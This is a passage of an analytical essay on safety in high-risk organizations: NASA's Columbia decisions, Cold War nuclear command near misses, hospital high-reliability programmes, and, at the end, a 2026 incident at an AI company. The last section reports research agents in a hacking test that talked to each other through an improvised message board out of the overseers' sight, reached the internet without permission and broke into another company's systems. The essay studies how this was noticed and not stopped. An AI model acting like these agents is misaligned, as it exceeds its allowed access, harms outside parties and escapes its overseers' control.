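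This is a good reply to the claim that the engineers knew Columbia was doomed. It is a weaker defence of the refusal to look, because the engineers did not know and were asking for images to find out. Rocha wrote on 21 January that without better pictures the answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". The strike also already stood out during the flight from minor problems such as a leaking water separator and a jammed camera, since the responsible contractor had classified it as outside past experience by the second day. Most of the engineers who agreed on 27 January that the flight was safe still wanted the images, but they had given up trying to show that the need was "mandatory".

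The images might have been too coarse to show the hole, and the crew might have died even if NASA had found it. But managers had not weighed those doubts against the effort and disruption of getting the images, because nobody had asked what it would involve. The military had started planning within about an hour of Hale's call, and the main drawback Ham identified was interrupting the experiments.

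The engineers were asking for much less than a sailor's right to halt work on a carrier's flight deck. A shuttle can't stay in orbit after its supplies run out, and unless somebody intervened, Columbia would return on schedule with whatever damage it had. If the engineers could have ordered a photograph without a manager's permission, they would have had a chance to find out whether anyone needed to intervene.

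### The Board's standard and its remedy

The Board judged the shuttle programme against high-reliability theory. It listed the characteristics of institutions that put reliability ahead of efficiency and schedule, and found that the programme fell short. One of the Board's models was SUBSAFE, which the US Navy set up in 1963, after the loss of the USS Thresher, to keep submarine hulls watertight. According to *Reflections on safety*, the Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. Like the Berkeley group's cases, SUBSAFE attracted attention because it had succeeded, which limits what the comparison can prove.

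SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* notes the Board's finding that the programme could not manage communication between its centralized and decentralized parts, a criticism that recalls Perrow's dilemma. Each part was capable on its own. Engineers from several organizations estimated the size and speed of the foam within two days, with remarkable accuracy, and Ham could cancel a military operation in minutes. But authority never passed from Ham to the engineers. La Porte and Consolini's emergency mode begins when people recognize a danger, but in January 2003 people at NASA disagreed about whether there was one, and the decision lay with the managers who would have had to give up authority.

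High-reliability theory has limits as a guide to reform. Marais (2005) argues in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that it, normal accident theory and normalization of deviance all offer useful insights but are a weak basis for assessing and managing risk. La Porte himself called organizational culture a "slippery concept" in a history volume published by NASA (2006), and cultural traits such as curiosity among managers are hard to create by order.

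The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) also recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and rule on every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This would put the burden of proof back on managers who wanted to keep flying despite the loss of foam, because they would have to convince engineers who had nothing to gain from an early launch. The Board also wanted headquarters to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. The Rogers Commission had made a similar recommendation 17 years earlier.

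NASA gave the new technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers. It soon changed this so that the authority ran through the engineering departments of its centres, parallel to the programme's chain of command. This kept the engineers close to the work but left them less separate from the rest of the agency than the Board had proposed. BTW Media reports that an independent panel found NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next launch. When Discovery flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank, and NASA stopped flights again to redesign it.

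NASA still had separate technical authorities in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station. Its thrusters failed on the approach, and the crew temporarily lost full control. In Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026), one unnamed staff member recalls that input was "filtered out or dismissed" if it did not fit the desired outcome, and another had stopped speaking up. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, found the failures of leadership and decision-making more troubling than the hardware faults. Having separate technical authorities evidently does not guarantee that managers will listen to dissent.

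NASA made a better decision about the return than it had in 2003, however. It judged the capsule unsafe for the crew, brought it back empty and kept the astronauts on the station until another spacecraft could take them home. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman took care not to equate the flight with Challenger or Columbia, although NASA now puts it in the same formal category of accident. He traced the pressure on staff to the agency's determination to have two independent crew spacecraft for redundancy.

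## Errors and secrecy in the American nuclear weapons command

NASA's managers had a launch schedule to keep, which gave them a reason to play down the foam. The military commands that ran America's nuclear weapons during the Cold War, by contrast, had a strong reason to avoid accidents, since one might have started a war that killed their members' families. They also had strict discipline, generous budgets and several backups for their most important systems. If good organization could prevent serious accidents anywhere, it should have done so in these commands, so the political scientist Scott Sagan chose them for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) as a hard test for Perrow's normal accident theory.

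The Strategic Air Command (SAC) controlled the bombers and the land-based missiles. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian body, watched for an incoming attack. Political leaders demanded that the weapons always be ready at a moment's notice, even after a Soviet attack, and that they never go off by accident or without authority. These demands were hard to meet together. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the passage in which Sagan explains them, using the scholar Peter Feaver's phrase "always/never". Keeping armed bombers in the air, for example, made them more ready but also gave them more chances to crash.

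### Two sets of predictions

Sagan stated the opposing view fairly. *High reliability organizations* quotes him as saying that its supporters believed organizations can "compensate for well-known human frailties", not that people are perfectly rational. He then worked out what each theory predicted. The table combines his list of high-reliability conditions with the summary of his own position in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz first published in 1995.

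| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory, as Sagan extended it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Leaders put safety first and the organization follows | Units also pursue output, size and their members' careers |
| Redundancy | Independent backups make the whole more reliable than its parts | Backups add complexity and can hide a common cause |
| Culture | Shared training produces the right response without an order | Loyalty breeds contempt for critics, and cover-ups |
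| Learning | The organization corrects itself after accidents and near misses | Leaders blame operators, who stop reporting |

Perrow had mainly written about the structure of technical systems. Sagan added organizational politics, which he thought explained why people build dangerous systems and why they learn so little from their mistakes.

Both theories expect accidental wars to be rare, so the absence of any could not show which theory was right. Sagan therefore studied near misses in formerly classified records, asking what had stopped each one and what the commands changed afterwards. High-reliability theory predicted that planned safeguards would have caught the errors and that procedures would have improved, whereas Sagan's view predicted that safeguards would sometimes have caused the trouble and that similar errors would have recurred. Purcell (2004), in *The Limits of Safety*,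 a review of the book, notes that Sagan used later events, such as the nuclear alert of 1973, to check whether anyone had learned from the earlier ones.

### The Moorestown warning

On 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis, a radar crew at Moorestown, New Jersey, was watching for a missile attack from Cuba. An operator was running a test tape that simulated one when a satellite rose over the horizon and appeared on the radar. The crew mistook what they saw for a real missile. According to a chronology of nuclear mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which relies on Sagan where sources disagree, the crew called NORAD shortly before 9 a.m. and predicted an impact 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02.

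The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that a recheck of the data seemed to confirm the reported attack. The recheck offered little protection because the data themselves were misleading. Other radars that covered the same area were not operating, and the office that normally told radar crews when to expect a satellite had been too busy with other crisis work to do so. The crisis had weakened an important check at the time when a false warning was most dangerous.

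NORAD realized that the alarm was false when nothing exploded at 9:02. This check did not depend on the Moorestown radar, but it worked only because people waited for the missile to land. An officer can risk waiting when one missile is reported heading for Florida. If a hundred had been reported heading for the bomber bases, waiting might have meant losing the bombers. Blair (2014) cites General Lee Butler, who commanded America's strategic forces near the end of the Cold War, on how the plans came to favour launching. Butler thought a president in a crisis would need far more will to withhold an attack than to authorize one.

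Sagan found that the commands did not change the relevant procedures afterwards. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how a training simulation was again mistaken for a real attack in November 1979, this time a massive one on the screens at NORAD's headquarters. Officers contacted the warning stations directly, learned that none had detected missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. This was a much better check than waiting for an explosion. NORAD then built a separate facility for such tests, 17 years after the Moorestown false alarm showed the danger of running them on a live warning system.

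### The bomber over Thule

One of the radars that would have given the first warning of a Soviet missile attack stood at Thule, in northern Greenland. SAC planned to get its bombers off the ground as soon as a warning came, so if it suddenly lost contact with the base, it needed to know whether the line had broken or the Soviet Union had destroyed the radar to hide a larger attack. NORAD installed "bomb alarms", sensors that would signal a nuclear explosion nearby. SAC also wanted its own source of information, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling above the base so that the crew could report whether it was still there.

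According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's chronology, SAC lost contact with NORAD and all its missile-warning sites on the night of 24 November 1961. The lines were supposed to follow independent routes, so a simultaneous failure looked like enemy action, and bomber crews across the United States started their engines. SAC then reached a B-52 near Thule by radio, and its crew confirmed that nobody had attacked. The lines had in fact all run through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

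On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out aboard the B-52 on watch. The crew had to bail out before they could tell SAC what was happening. The empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles away with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The designers had meant to prevent one in such a crash, but according to the chronology, nobody could guarantee that at the time.

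The table shows what SAC would have learned from its three sources in different circumstances.

| What happened | Direct link to Thule | Bomb alarm | B-52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications fail | Silent | No explosion | Reports that the base is intact |
| Soviet nuclear attack on the base | Silent | Explosion | Silent, or reports an attack |
| B-52 crashes and no bomb explodes, as in 1968 | Working | No explosion | Silent |
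| B-52 crashes close to the base and a bomb explodes | Silent | Explosion | Silent |

An accidental bomb explosion close to the base would have looked just like a Soviet attack. Every instrument would have worked correctly, and the bomb alarm, meant to prevent a mistake, would have made the wrong conclusion more convincing. According to the chronology, the map of bomber routes that the president had approved showed no flights near Thule, so his advisers would have had little reason to suspect an American aircraft.

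Geoffrey Forden's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) treats the case as a warning about safeguards that are not fully independent of what they protect. The bomber was a way to check for a nuclear attack, but it could also cause something that looked like one. Sagan reports that nobody in the Pentagon or at SAC's headquarters had imagined this. A list of safeguards would not have revealed the danger, because each was sensible by itself. To find it, someone had to ask how each safeguard could fail and what the others would then indicate.

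This does not show that the flights made war more likely overall. In a little over six years, a bomber near Thule once helped SAC to rule out an attack and once crashed. On that slim record, the flights reduced the danger if an unexplained silence was more likely to start a war than a crash was to set off a bomb and mislead commanders. But an unarmed aircraft could have watched the base equally well, without the risk of a crash setting off a bomb on board. The B-52 carried bombs because it was also part of the airborne alert, which SAC kept flying so that a surprise attack could not destroy every bomber on the ground.

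In *Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan later applied the same reasoning to guards at nuclear plants. Each extra guard may help to repel an attack but may also be an insider who helps the attackers. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replies that this risk is a reason to consider the number carefully, and that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit, as he notes Sagan acknowledges. Similarly, a third source of information could still have been useful at Thule, where the trouble came from using an armed aircraft to provide it.

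The airborne alert ended soon after the crash. It had already led to serious accidents, including one at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and one over Spain in 1966. Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes that the Pentagon took seven years after Goldsboro to stop the flights. Civilian officials made the decision, and SAC still planned to send armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

### Why the commands learned so little

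The worst failure to learn that Sagan describes was a cover-up, and it involved no complicated equipment. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and on their own authority, which was a serious violation of the safety rules. When investigators looked into it after the crisis, somebody altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

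People hide errors partly because they fear blame. A commander who investigates an accident has an interest in finding that an operator caused it, because this clears the commander and because dismissing an operator is usually easier than changing a procedure. Operators know this and report as little as they can. Strict command makes the problem worse, since the superior who receives the report also controls the operator's career. The carriers' practice of not punishing honest false alarms shows that the problem can be avoided even under strict command.

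Loyalty to the unit can have the same effect even when nobody fears punishment. Weick had argued that shared training could coordinate people who could not consult one another. Sagan thought that strong military socialization also made people too concerned with their organization's reputation and too ready to dismiss outsiders and internal critics. The officers at Malmstrom may well have believed they were doing their duty by making the missiles ready faster. A strict command probably strengthens this loyalty, especially if its members live and work apart from everyone else.

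Secrecy between units kept people from combining what they knew. Early in the Cuban missile crisis, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a test scheduled before the crisis. Soviet intelligence might have learned about the warheads and mistaken the test for the start of an attack, but nobody in the organizations responsible had thought of this. A strict command could help here, because one commander in charge of both activities can order the units to compare plans. It would help less if information only traveled upwards, because the few people at the top would then have to notice every dangerous combination themselves.

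Reports written to protect the organization do the most lasting damage, because later investigators rely on them. After the Thule crash, American officials claimed that the bomber had diverted to Greenland because of an emergency, but documents declassified in the 1990s showed that such flights were routine. Johns Hopkins APL, a defence research laboratory, quotes a Defense Department assessment of the missile crisis that praised the military's "exemplary degree of professional competence and skill". The praise may have been largely deserved, but if officers hid what happened at Malmstrom from their superiors, an assessment based on what those superiors knew could not have taken it into account. Strict command encourages such reports when each level describes its own conduct to the level above and no outsider can check, as a regulator and reviewers from other companies could at nuclear power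 plants.

Sagan concludes that the commands learned little from the 1962 incidents and repeated many of the same dangerous operations in the alert of October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war.

Central control also influenced what the Soviet Union built. Blair describes a political culture of control from the top, in which leaders built deep command bunkers and a "dead hand" system that automated retaliation. Such a system reduces the risk that a local officer will act without orders, but leaves fewer people who could notice that a warning is false.

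### The exchange with the Berkeley group

In a 1994 reply to Sagan, "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had described how some unusually reliable organizations worked and had never claimed that good design could prevent every accident. Schulman, another member of the group, has since written that error is still possible in such organizations, "if not an ongoing fact of life". Defenders of the high-reliability view could add that the American commands had handled thousands of weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. On their reading, an error caught in time is evidence that the organization is resilient.

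Sagan had already conceded part of this in his book, where he concluded that the commands performed "with less success than we knew" but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He blamed limits that no organization could remove rather than incompetent staff, and he gave luck part of the credit for the outcome. In his 1994 reply to his critics, he called for a political theory of reliability that would explain when people inside an organization have an interest in safety.

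Perrow welcomed the book as an "enhancement" of his own theory. He agreed that organizations should try hard to be safe, but maintained that even their best efforts would sometimes fail in the most complex and tightly coupled systems.

A near miss does not refute high-reliability theory if the theory allows for errors, and a long period without a disaster does not refute normal accident theory if that theory predicts only rare ones. The commands' responses to near misses are more informative. The high-reliability theorists expected organizations to learn from such events, but at Malmstrom people falsified the record instead. La Porte's side could fairly respond that a command that hides its errors lacks one of the conditions for high reliability, so its failures are weak evidence about organizations that meet all of them. But this makes the theory less reassuring, because discipline, money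 and a strong motive to avoid disaster had not been enough to stop the command from hiding its errors.

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that adding interest groups and power to Perrow's theory replaces it rather than extending it. Sagan's cases partly support him. Complexity explains much of what happened at Moorestown and Thule, but the altered evidence at Malmstrom can be explained simply by people having something to hide, which happens in simple organizations too.

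Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) think both schools blur the difference between reliability and safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers intended, but a system can be dangerous even when all its parts are reliable. The bomb alarm at Thule, for instance, would have worked as its designers intended if it had reported an accidental explosion, but its report might have helped to start a war. Rijpma (1997), in *Complexity, Tight-Coupling and Reliability*, tried to break the deadlock by asking how methods such as redundancy change a system's complexity and coupling. More than two decades later, Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, found that the core arguments had hardly changed and some issues remained unresolved.

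### What a record without catastrophe can prove

No accidental nuclear war occurred in the 44 years between the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and the publication of *The Limits of Safety*. The table shows how likely that record would be at a constant annual risk, and what the same risk would mean over the next century.

| Annual chance of accidental nuclear war | Chance of 44 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
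|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 10% |
| 1% | 64% | 63% |
| 5% | 10% | 99% |

The clean record is fairly good evidence against an annual risk of 5% or more. It hardly helps distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, although a 1% annual risk makes a catastrophe more likely than not over a century. The record is also compatible with the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate that the chance of nuclear deterrence failing, for any reason, is around 1% a year. Even the evidence against higher risks is weaker than it looks, because a war might have left nobody alive to assess the risk.

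Near misses can supply some of the missing information if investigators know what prevented a disaster. At Thule, the design of the bombs prevented a nuclear explosion, as intended, but it was luck that the abandoned aircraft came down seven miles from the base rather than on it. After the Goldsboro crash, a government weapons engineer concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The switch worked, but a system with several safeguards should not have come to depend on the last one.

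This evidence is also incomplete. Many American records are still secret, Soviet records are even harder to obtain, and an incident like the one at Malmstrom is counted only if somebody later discovers that the original report was false.

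## Hospitals that tried to copy the pattern

The carriers, control centres and nuclear plants in the Berkeley studies had built up their habits over years, before anyone called them high-reliability organizations. We can't tell from their record whether an organization without such habits could acquire them on purpose. Hospitals have made the largest attempt, so they provide the best evidence.

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that medical errors killed more Americans than road accidents, breast cancer or AIDS. In 2008 a federal health agency published a guide to applying Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles in hospitals. *Striving for high reliability in healthcare* (Rotteau, Goldman and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 2,000 healthcare organizations in North America have since adopted the same training and routines.

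The high-reliability pattern fits hospitals awkwardly because patients are already ill and some die despite excellent care, so a bad outcome is weak evidence that anyone made a mistake. One physician told Rotteau's team that the phrase "preoccupation with failure" needed rewording, because the biggest failure is death and nobody can prevent every death.

### What a programme contains

A Canadian children's hospital began a typical programme, called Caring Safely, in 2015. It introduced a short daily meeting about current safety problems. All staff had to take error-prevention training, which taught them to keep a questioning attitude and to use an "assertion tool", a structured way to challenge a colleague. Volunteer safety coaches encouraged their colleagues to use these techniques. Anyone who reported a near miss, called a "good catch", got a personal thank-you note, copied to their manager.

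Hospitals have two versions of the carrier crew's power to halt work. A surgical time-out is a scheduled pause in which the team confirms the patient and the operation before anyone cuts. Some hospitals also tell staff that anyone may "stop the line", a phrase from car factories, where workers can halt the assembly line when they see a fault. A junior nurse needs less courage to speak up during a time-out because the surgeon has already stopped. Halting an operation in progress means interrupting the surgeon while the patient is under anaesthetic, and the delay may be dangerous.

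Rotteau and her colleagues interviewed 71 people at the Canadian hospital between 2017 and 2019. Executives said the daily meeting had shown them frontline work that some of them had known nothing about. One nurse thought the programme's best effect was making it legitimate to say "I don't agree", though medicine was "still very hierarchical". But interviewees struggled to name anything in the programme that supported deference to expertise, and they gave few examples of changing how they worked in that respect.

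Nurses made up more than 80% of the safety coaches, and many of them had hours of extra training. Doctors described little or no follow-up after the first course. When the interviewers raised "reluctance to simplify", one surgeon replied that surgeons want to simplify as much as possible. On a flight deck, the sailor who calls a halt and the officer who has to accept it both know the rule, but the hospital put much more effort into the people who might need to speak up than into those who would need to listen.

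### A fall to zero

The most striking result comes from Genesis Health System, an American hospital group that reported eliminating serious safety events over nine years. In 2019, the VA Evidence Synthesis Program, which reviews research for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, examined this and similar claims.

*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of notes on an online forum, describes a method for counting serious safety events that appears to come from the Genesis report. A serious safety event was a departure from the standard of care that reached the patient and caused more than minor temporary harm. This excludes a death despite correct treatment and a wrong drug that a nurse catches in time. Staff reported anything unusual to the risk department, where a specialist reviewed the report and, if harm seemed possible, asked the chief medical officer for an investigation.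 Doctors had no formal training in reporting and mostly told nurses, who entered the report for them. An event could go uncounted at any of these steps. The notes also call "standard of care" a vague term, since the count depends on what the standard is.

The VA reviewers found three other programmes with large drops in the rate of serious events. The table gives these rates per 10,000 adjusted patient-days, a measure of hospital workload that includes outpatients.

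| Programme | Rate before | Years | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Children's Hospital Association (eight hospitals) | 0.9 | 2 | 55% |
| Nationwide Children's Hospital | 1.15 | 2 | 83% |
| Cincinnati Children's Hospital | 0.9 | 4 | 67% |
| Genesis Health System | Not given in the review | 9 | 100% |

A hospital with 200,000 adjusted patient-days a year would have about 23 serious events at Nationwide's starting rate and about four after an 83% fall.

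All four organizations compared their own figures before and after the programme began, and none compared them with figures from similar hospitals that had no programme. Hospitals were also introducing electronic records and better treatments for particular diseases during these years, and either could have reduced harm. Small numbers also weaken the Genesis result. A hospital group that averaged one serious event a year would have a 37% chance of having none in any given year.

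The four results are also not fully independent. All four organizations hired the same consulting firm, and the statewide figure probably includes Nationwide and Cincinnati, which are both children's hospitals in Ohio. Only the Genesis result supports the VA reviewers' view that longer programmes produced larger reductions, since Nationwide reported a larger reduction after two years than Cincinnati did after four.

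Besides trying to change attitudes, Nationwide increased its quality-improvement staff from 8 to 33 between 2007 and 2012, and their budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million. Having 25 more people looking for hazards might reduce harm even if no other employees knew the five principles. The Ohio hospitals had also agreed not to compete on safety, much as nuclear companies cooperate through INPO, and a 2010 state law gave them legal protection when they shared data about their errors.

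### Better teams with more recorded errors

Amy Edmondson, an organizational researcher later at Harvard, published a study in 1996 that makes all such figures harder to interpret. She surveyed the staff of eight hospital units about their leadership and teamwork, and compared the answers with the drug errors investigators had recorded in each unit. The units with better leadership and working relationships had more recorded errors, although she had expected well-led teams to make fewer.

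Edmondson suspected that their members were simply more willing to report mistakes. She sent in an observer who knew neither the error figures nor the survey results. He found large differences in how openly people talked about mistakes, and the more open units had more recorded errors. In some of the others, staff kept quiet because they expected to get into trouble. Edmondson's study showed that ranking units by recorded errors could put them in the wrong order. It did not show that the better-led units were safer, because it covered only eight units and nobody knew how many errors each had really made.

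Suppose staff make 100 errors a month and report 20 of them. A successful programme cuts the errors to 80 and persuades staff to report half, so recorded errors double to 40 although actual errors have fallen by a fifth. A manager who instead frightens staff into reporting only 10 of the original 100 errors will appear to have halved the error rate.

Serious harm is harder to hide than a harmless wrong dose, so counts of serious events should suffer less from this problem. But someone still has to report the event, and someone else has to decide that poor care caused it. In staff surveys at Cincinnati, openness of communication declined over the period in which serious events reportedly fell by 67%, and staff felt no safer from punishment for errors. Better procedures could have reduced harm without making staff more open, but staff may also have reported less.

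A better test is a measure that doesn't depend on a colleague's willingness to report, such as laboratory-confirmed infections or outside reviewers' checks of a sample of patient records. Reports are still useful for finding hazards, so a hospital that wants them should be careful about rewarding managers for low report counts.

### The veterans' hospitals

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US veterans, has tried the approach on the largest scale. It began with a pilot at the Harry S. Truman hospital in Missouri. According to *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022), from 2016 to 2018 the hospital's leaders walked round the wards every day, staff discussed safety at a monthly forum, and the hospital trained people to analyse the causes of accidents and to practise "just culture", which means treating honest mistakes differently from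 recklessness.

Reports of events that did no serious harm rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, while reports of near misses that could have caused severe harm fell from 104 to 42. Staff had evidently not stopped reporting, which makes the fall in near misses more believable. But the rise was more than twice as large as the fall, so staff could have produced the whole fall by classifying some events as less serious than before. The number of events that caused death or permanent injury did not change significantly.

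The VHA then extended the programme nationwide, and it covered 170 medical centres by its sixth year, according to *Frontline Supervisor Perspectives on Enabling High Reliability and Fostering a Just Culture*. The VA reviewers had recommended starting at some hospitals while others waited, to create the comparison group that earlier studies lacked, and the VHA did start in stages. *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework in a Large Integrated Health Care* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) compared the 18 hospitals and other facilities that began in 2019 with 121 that began in 2020 or 2021.

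Safety culture scores rose in both groups. The early starters gained more on openness about errors (4.95 points against 3.25) and slightly more on teamwork. Their just-culture score rose by 0.3, while the other group's fell by 0.6. The early starters also reported more events and near misses. Events that caused temporary harm rose slightly in the early group and fell in the other. The two groups did not differ significantly on serious harm.

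This is the best comparison available, but it is still weak. The VHA chose the first 18 sites because they already had stronger safety records and more committed leaders. The other sites started soon afterwards, so by the later years Sawyer's team was comparing older programmes with newer ones, and the pandemic disrupted all of them.

*High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) searched for every study since 2016 that linked these programmes to the safety of patients or staff, and kept eleven studies from 3,305 search results. The review did not grade the studies' quality, and their results on serious harm were mixed. A stricter review for a US health agency by Fricke, Galligan and colleagues (2025) apparently included only two studies.

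Morales and colleagues draw more optimistic conclusions than their evidence supports. They count the Truman hospital among the places where serious events fell, although their table shows no significant change. They also suggest that harmful events rose at the early VHA sites because staff had become better at reporting them. Edmondson's study makes that explanation quite plausible. But if a fall in recorded harm means safer care and a rise means better reporting, no result could count against the programme. An evaluator has to say in advance which measures should rise and which should fall.

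### Careful staff or a better system

In *Safety-III*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that most efforts to make healthcare safer have concentrated on doctors and nurses, even though they have little control over how a hospital runs. The Institute of Medicine blamed bad systems rather than bad people in 1999, yet hospitals kept trying to change the people. Leveson notes that a 2014 government report credited the significant improvements since 1999 to system-wide changes, such as changes in how hospitals are paid and how they share information.

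A pharmacist at the Canadian hospital reported often feeling pressure to approve a prepared medicine even when its printed label was not properly readable, which fits Leveson's argument. A programme that trains staff to speak up would encourage the pharmacist to refuse. Leveson would presumably ask why the hospital was producing unreadable labels and why the work was so rushed. If nobody fixes either problem, the pharmacist will need the courage to refuse each time a label is unreadable.

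People who run these programmes can answer that they do redesign the system. The VA reviewers found that common components included standard checklists, electronic tracking of problems and better analysis of their causes. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, made a similar case for the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Their model combines committed leaders and a culture of safety with formal methods for improving how work gets done. Hospitals also can't know what to redesign until people report problems.

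At the Canadian hospital, one new rule required staff to discuss every day whether a patient still needed a central line, a tube into a large vein that can let in infection. On one ward this grew into a wider discussion of how well the line was working and how to disturb it less often. The new routine gave staff a reason to speak, so they didn't need courage to do it.

The programmes work less well in practice than their designs suggest, though. Some staff at the same hospital worried that Caring Safely did more to explain past errors than to bring about changes that would prevent new ones. Rotteau and colleagues concluded that the programme treated safety too much as a matter for individuals, which made it harder for people to act together.

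*Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation on patient handling injury* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) also gives Leveson some support. It examined how often workers at 124 VHA facilities hurt themselves lifting or moving patients. Neither the length of a facility's programme nor its staff's opinion of it was significantly linked to the injury rate. Facilities with more staff per patient had fewer injuries, but this link was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for facility size and complexity.

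### Size, speed and durability

Another hospital should probably expect less than the 55% to 100% reductions in the early reports. When 32 American children's hospitals joined a common programme between 2012 and 2015, their rate of serious safety events fell by about a third, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days. Eight of the nine hospital-acquired conditions they tracked, such as infections and pressure ulcers, also fell by 9% to 71%. This study had no comparison group either, and the VHA study, which did have one, found no significant difference in serious harm. Serious events are rare enough that the VHA study might have missed a modest benefit. The reduction within three years could plausibly be anywhere from too small to detect to about a third.

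It isn't clear that a hospital gets safer by adopting more of the programme. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, scored 25 children's hospitals on how fully they had adopted high-reliability practices. The overall score had no significant association with harm to patients. Hospitals that scored higher on safety culture, taken separately, did have less harm, but the researchers tested several scores on a small number of hospitals, so this result might be due to chance.

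Attitudes seem to change slowly. In 2024, staff at the VHA facilities that had begun the programme in 2019 rated their workplace's adoption of it at 3.83 out of 5, while staff at those that had begun in 2021 or 2022 rated it at 3.75. An extra two or three years made a difference of less than a tenth of a point, and even that may be because the sites chosen to go first were already ahead. Staff become more willing to report errors within a year or two, but the reported falls in serious harm come from programmes that had run for at least two years.

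Whether the improvements last is the least certain. Genesis reported nine years of improvement, but Chassin and Loeb found that hospitals generally struggle to sustain progress and suffer from "project fatigue" because so many problems need attention at once. The VA reviewers could not tell whether staff had stayed committed to the programmes, since few hospitals had checked whether people still attended the training or filed reports.

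## AI companies in 2026: who noticed errors and who could stop work

On 17 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, contacted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had just announced a break-in, and OpenAI, a customer, wanted to know whether its data was affected. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, had broken in.

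Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The evidence comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, with a timeline precise to the minute. OpenAI prepared this account of its own failure with outside lawyers and security consultants. But the report includes several facts that embarrass the company, and it shows who noticed what, and when, in more detail than companies usually publish.

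### Checks before a release

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company. It assesses what the most advanced models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. It therefore has less power than the independent technical authority that investigators proposed for NASA, which could have refused a waiver by itself. A Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above the company's managers and oversees safety practices. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay the release of a model.

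The power to delay releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It did the damage while OpenAI was testing how well it could hack. OpenAI ran these tests as a safety measure, but with some safeguards switched off, to learn the model's full abilities before deciding what protection such models would need.

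### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also give certain staff an anonymous way to report dangers, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. A similar rule would have helped the controllers at Reagan National, whose proposal to move the helicopter route disappeared, although a company can send updates without fixing the reported danger.

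The act protects employees from retaliation only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside research groups.

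Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was one. Most of the definition requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. One clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

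In the European Union, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to begin in August 2026, and it covers contractors and job applicants. A researcher who sees a dangerous training run can, in principle, report it without being punished, but neither law gives employees the authority to stop work, so whether he can halt the run depends on the company.

### Three chances to stop

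OpenAI intended its agents to work separately, and most of them offline. On 12 May an agent in a training run used an internal service to leave a message asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found such messages and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that date an internal team observed both the messaging and the internet access. OpenAI does not say whom the team told, and it reports no halt.

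On 26 June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the same service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test. They recognized that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents continued for another week, until they overloaded the service and it failed on 4 July.

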